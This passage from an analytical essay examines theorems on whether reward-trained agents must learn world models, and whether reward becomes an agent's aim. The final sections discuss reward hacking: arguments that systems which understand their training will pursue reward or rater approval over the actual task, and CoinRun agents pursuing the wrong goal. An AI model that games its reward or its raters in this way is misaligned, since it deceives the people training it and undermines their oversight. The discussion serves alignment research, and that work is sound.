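of the success it could have had. When the better side wins 80% of the time, an agent that loses 10% of its possible success picks the worse side only 13% of the time, so it must be able to tell the two apart. When the better side wins 51% of the time, an agent that always picks the worse side loses only 4%. Success therefore reveals little about distinctions that hardly affect it. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this type can make an agent distinguish states that its goals never test.

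### What the theorems leave out

Richens and colleagues say that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a world model. The agent may not use that model, even though it can be recovered from the policy. The chess probes had the same limitation, since they showed that the network encoded a concept, but interventions were needed to test whether the network used it.

The theorem also doesn't apply to AlphaZero. It trained for one goal, and most chess positions can't be reached from most others because, for example, a captured pawn never returns. More importantly, the theorem concerns a different kind of knowledge. A world model of chess would contain the rules, which AlphaZero's designers supplied, and the opponent's likely replies. King safety is a shortcut for estimating how a game played by those rules will turn out. Knowing the rules isn't always enough to judge this. In Nim, for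 example, a player can know exactly what every move does and still not know who is winning.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, reach a stronger conclusion by requiring more of the agent. It has to keep making good decisions when its environment changes, knowing what has changed but without retraining. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward whose patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep deciding well, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other.

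They prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the best decisions under a large set of such changes are enough to work out the causal relations among all the variables that influence the reward. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak causal links. The proof doesn't cover variables with no influence on the reward. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the rest of the environment, so it doesn't apply to chess.

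Richens and Everitt explicitly deny that their theorem shows reward is enough for an agent to learn a causal model. An agent may need a causal model to earn high reward everywhere, but it cannot learn one if its training data fit several models equally well. CoinRun's original levels had this problem because they fitted both a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end.

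### How little a single goal can require

These theorems demand competence at many goals or under many changes. An agent with one fixed goal can succeed with much less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. Such an agent repeatedly updates its estimate v of how good each state is:

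new v(s) = average of [r + γ v(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the state that follows, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if this update gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions will get the same results from either model.

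Suppose a corridor leads a robot to a red room 80% of the time and to a blue room 20%. A faulty model puts these probabilities at 10% and 90%. Both rooms have an exit, but only the red room has a charger. The robot earns no reward for walking down the corridor, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Goal | Value of red room | Value of blue room | Corridor's value, true model | Corridor's value, faulty model |
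|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the building | 1 | 1 | 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.9 | 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9 |
| Recharge | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

A robot that only has to leave can treat the two rooms as one, and its faulty model will never reduce its reward, but a robot that has to recharge needs to tell them apart. Like the first robot, AlphaZero treated stalemate and checkmate alike in the chess variant where both count as wins.

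Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until just the true model remains. This is consistent with the result of Richens and colleagues, whose agents must be able to pursue any individual state as a goal and so cannot treat two states as one. Ignoring irrelevant distinctions can also help. When Grimm and colleagues limited the size of the models, those trained for value equivalence generally led to better behaviour than those trained to predict the next state. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, explains that the usual training methods ignore what a model is for, so they may use the model's capacity on irrelevant details.

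In principle, a program can win at chess with very few concepts. With unlimited computing power, it could search every line to the end without any notion of king safety. That concept is useful to a program that must judge positions quickly, though a program with a different design might rely on a different shortcut. Hammersborg and Strümke's agent for 4×5 chess apparently played perfectly with only a weak representation of check. The concepts a system needs therefore depend on its computing limits and the situations it meets, as well as on its goal.

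### Is reward enough?

Theorems also support the claim that reward leads to success, but only under conditions that large tasks don't meet. Researchers have proved that some simple reinforcement learning algorithms, which keep a separate estimate for every state and action, eventually find an optimal policy if, among other conditions, the agent tries every action in every state again and again. No program could do this in chess. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner adds that an agent in the real world that tried every action would quickly die.

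*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known defence of the claim for realistic agents. Its first author also led the AlphaZero papers. It proposes that we can understand intelligence, and all its associated abilities, as serving to maximise reward. In one example, an agent earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand the tides, persuade people to help, and eventually build a company. The paper cites AlphaZero as evidence, because a reward for winning was enough to produce skill in openings, endgames, piece mobility and king safety.

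Much of this argument concerns what success requires. If an agent needs an ability to earn high reward in an environment, then any agent that earns high reward there has that ability. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful reinforcement learners will earn high reward in practice if they are placed in rich environments. They give no guarantee of how much experience this would take, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They also say that, over long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible".

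They also consider the objection that reward may contain too little information to learn from, and answer that agents can use other signals. An agent can learn to predict future reward and use those predictions as feedback for earlier states. It can also predict what it will observe, or watch other agents. This is a good answer for many tasks, and the contrastive agents that reached distant goals without any reward support it. But each method works by supplying a learnable signal that the reward lacks. The paper doesn't explain how an agent could learn something when these extra signals fail too, so it gives no argument against the limited reading.

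A defender of the strong reading could reply that the natural world, unlike a hidden parity rule, is full of partial successes. That may be true, but then the guarantee depends partly on those partial successes. The defender would have to show that they exist for every concept a goal needs, including those needed only in rare situations. Silver and colleagues claim only that an agent that keeps improving its reward will acquire the abilities its environment "repeatedly" demands.

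Published critics have mostly attacked other parts of the proposal. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the proposal so vague as to be almost meaningless, and objects that Silver and colleagues' paper repeats its thesis instead of offering specific evidence. The charge of vagueness is partly fair, because Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds at maximising reward, perhaps with algorithms nobody has discovered yet, so any failure can be blamed on the agent. The complaint about evidence goes too far, because AlphaZero is evidence, though only from games with unusually good feedback.

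Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number as the reward. The alternative is a vector reward, which has a separate number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Separate numbers could still make learning easier by showing an agent which objective it is failing at, much as KataGo's ownership targets show which part of the board it misjudged. But an agent that never makes progress on any objective receives only zeros, so it learns no more from a vector reward than from a single number.

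### Whether reward becomes the agent's aim

Even an agent that learns to earn high reward may not be trying to get reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising trash and grasping it. Even if the robot later finds out what the button does, Turner sees no reason to expect it to press the button, because training has never strengthened a plan to do so.

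Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Training cannot favour such agents if reward and task completion always occur together, because selecting for reward then selects equally for everything that accompanies it. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are one possible result. Turner also compares training with evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people who care about many other things.

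Turner later added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. AlphaZero differs because its search favours moves with a high estimated result, so its designers built the pursuit of winning, but not of material, into the program. AlphaZero's sacrifices show that it developed the concept of material because the concept helps it win, without adopting material as a goal.

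In the comments on the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to get it more reward than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour systems that pursue reward. His argument depends on training that includes cases where reward and task differ. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that a system might settle on completing the task before it meets such cases, and might then avoid exploring them.

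Byrnes argued that a slight advantage in reward need not be decisive, since other parts of the training procedure, such as regularization (a penalty that favours simpler networks), can favour a system that earns a little less. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible when small differences are everywhere. For example, a system trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will reward. The CoinRun results suggest that small differences can matter a great deal, because moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what the agents pursued. But those agents did not understand their own training, and Christiano's argument is about systems that do.

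Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that the paper already contained Turner's basic point, since it distinguished the objective used in training from the one a trained system pursues. Turner answered that calling reward an objective at all is misleading.

*Two notions of a goal*, a later response, separates the states that an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes it during learning. If training stops, the agent keeps pursuing those states, but reward no longer changes which states it pursues. If an agent never stops learning, as with people, later rewards can still change which states it pursues.
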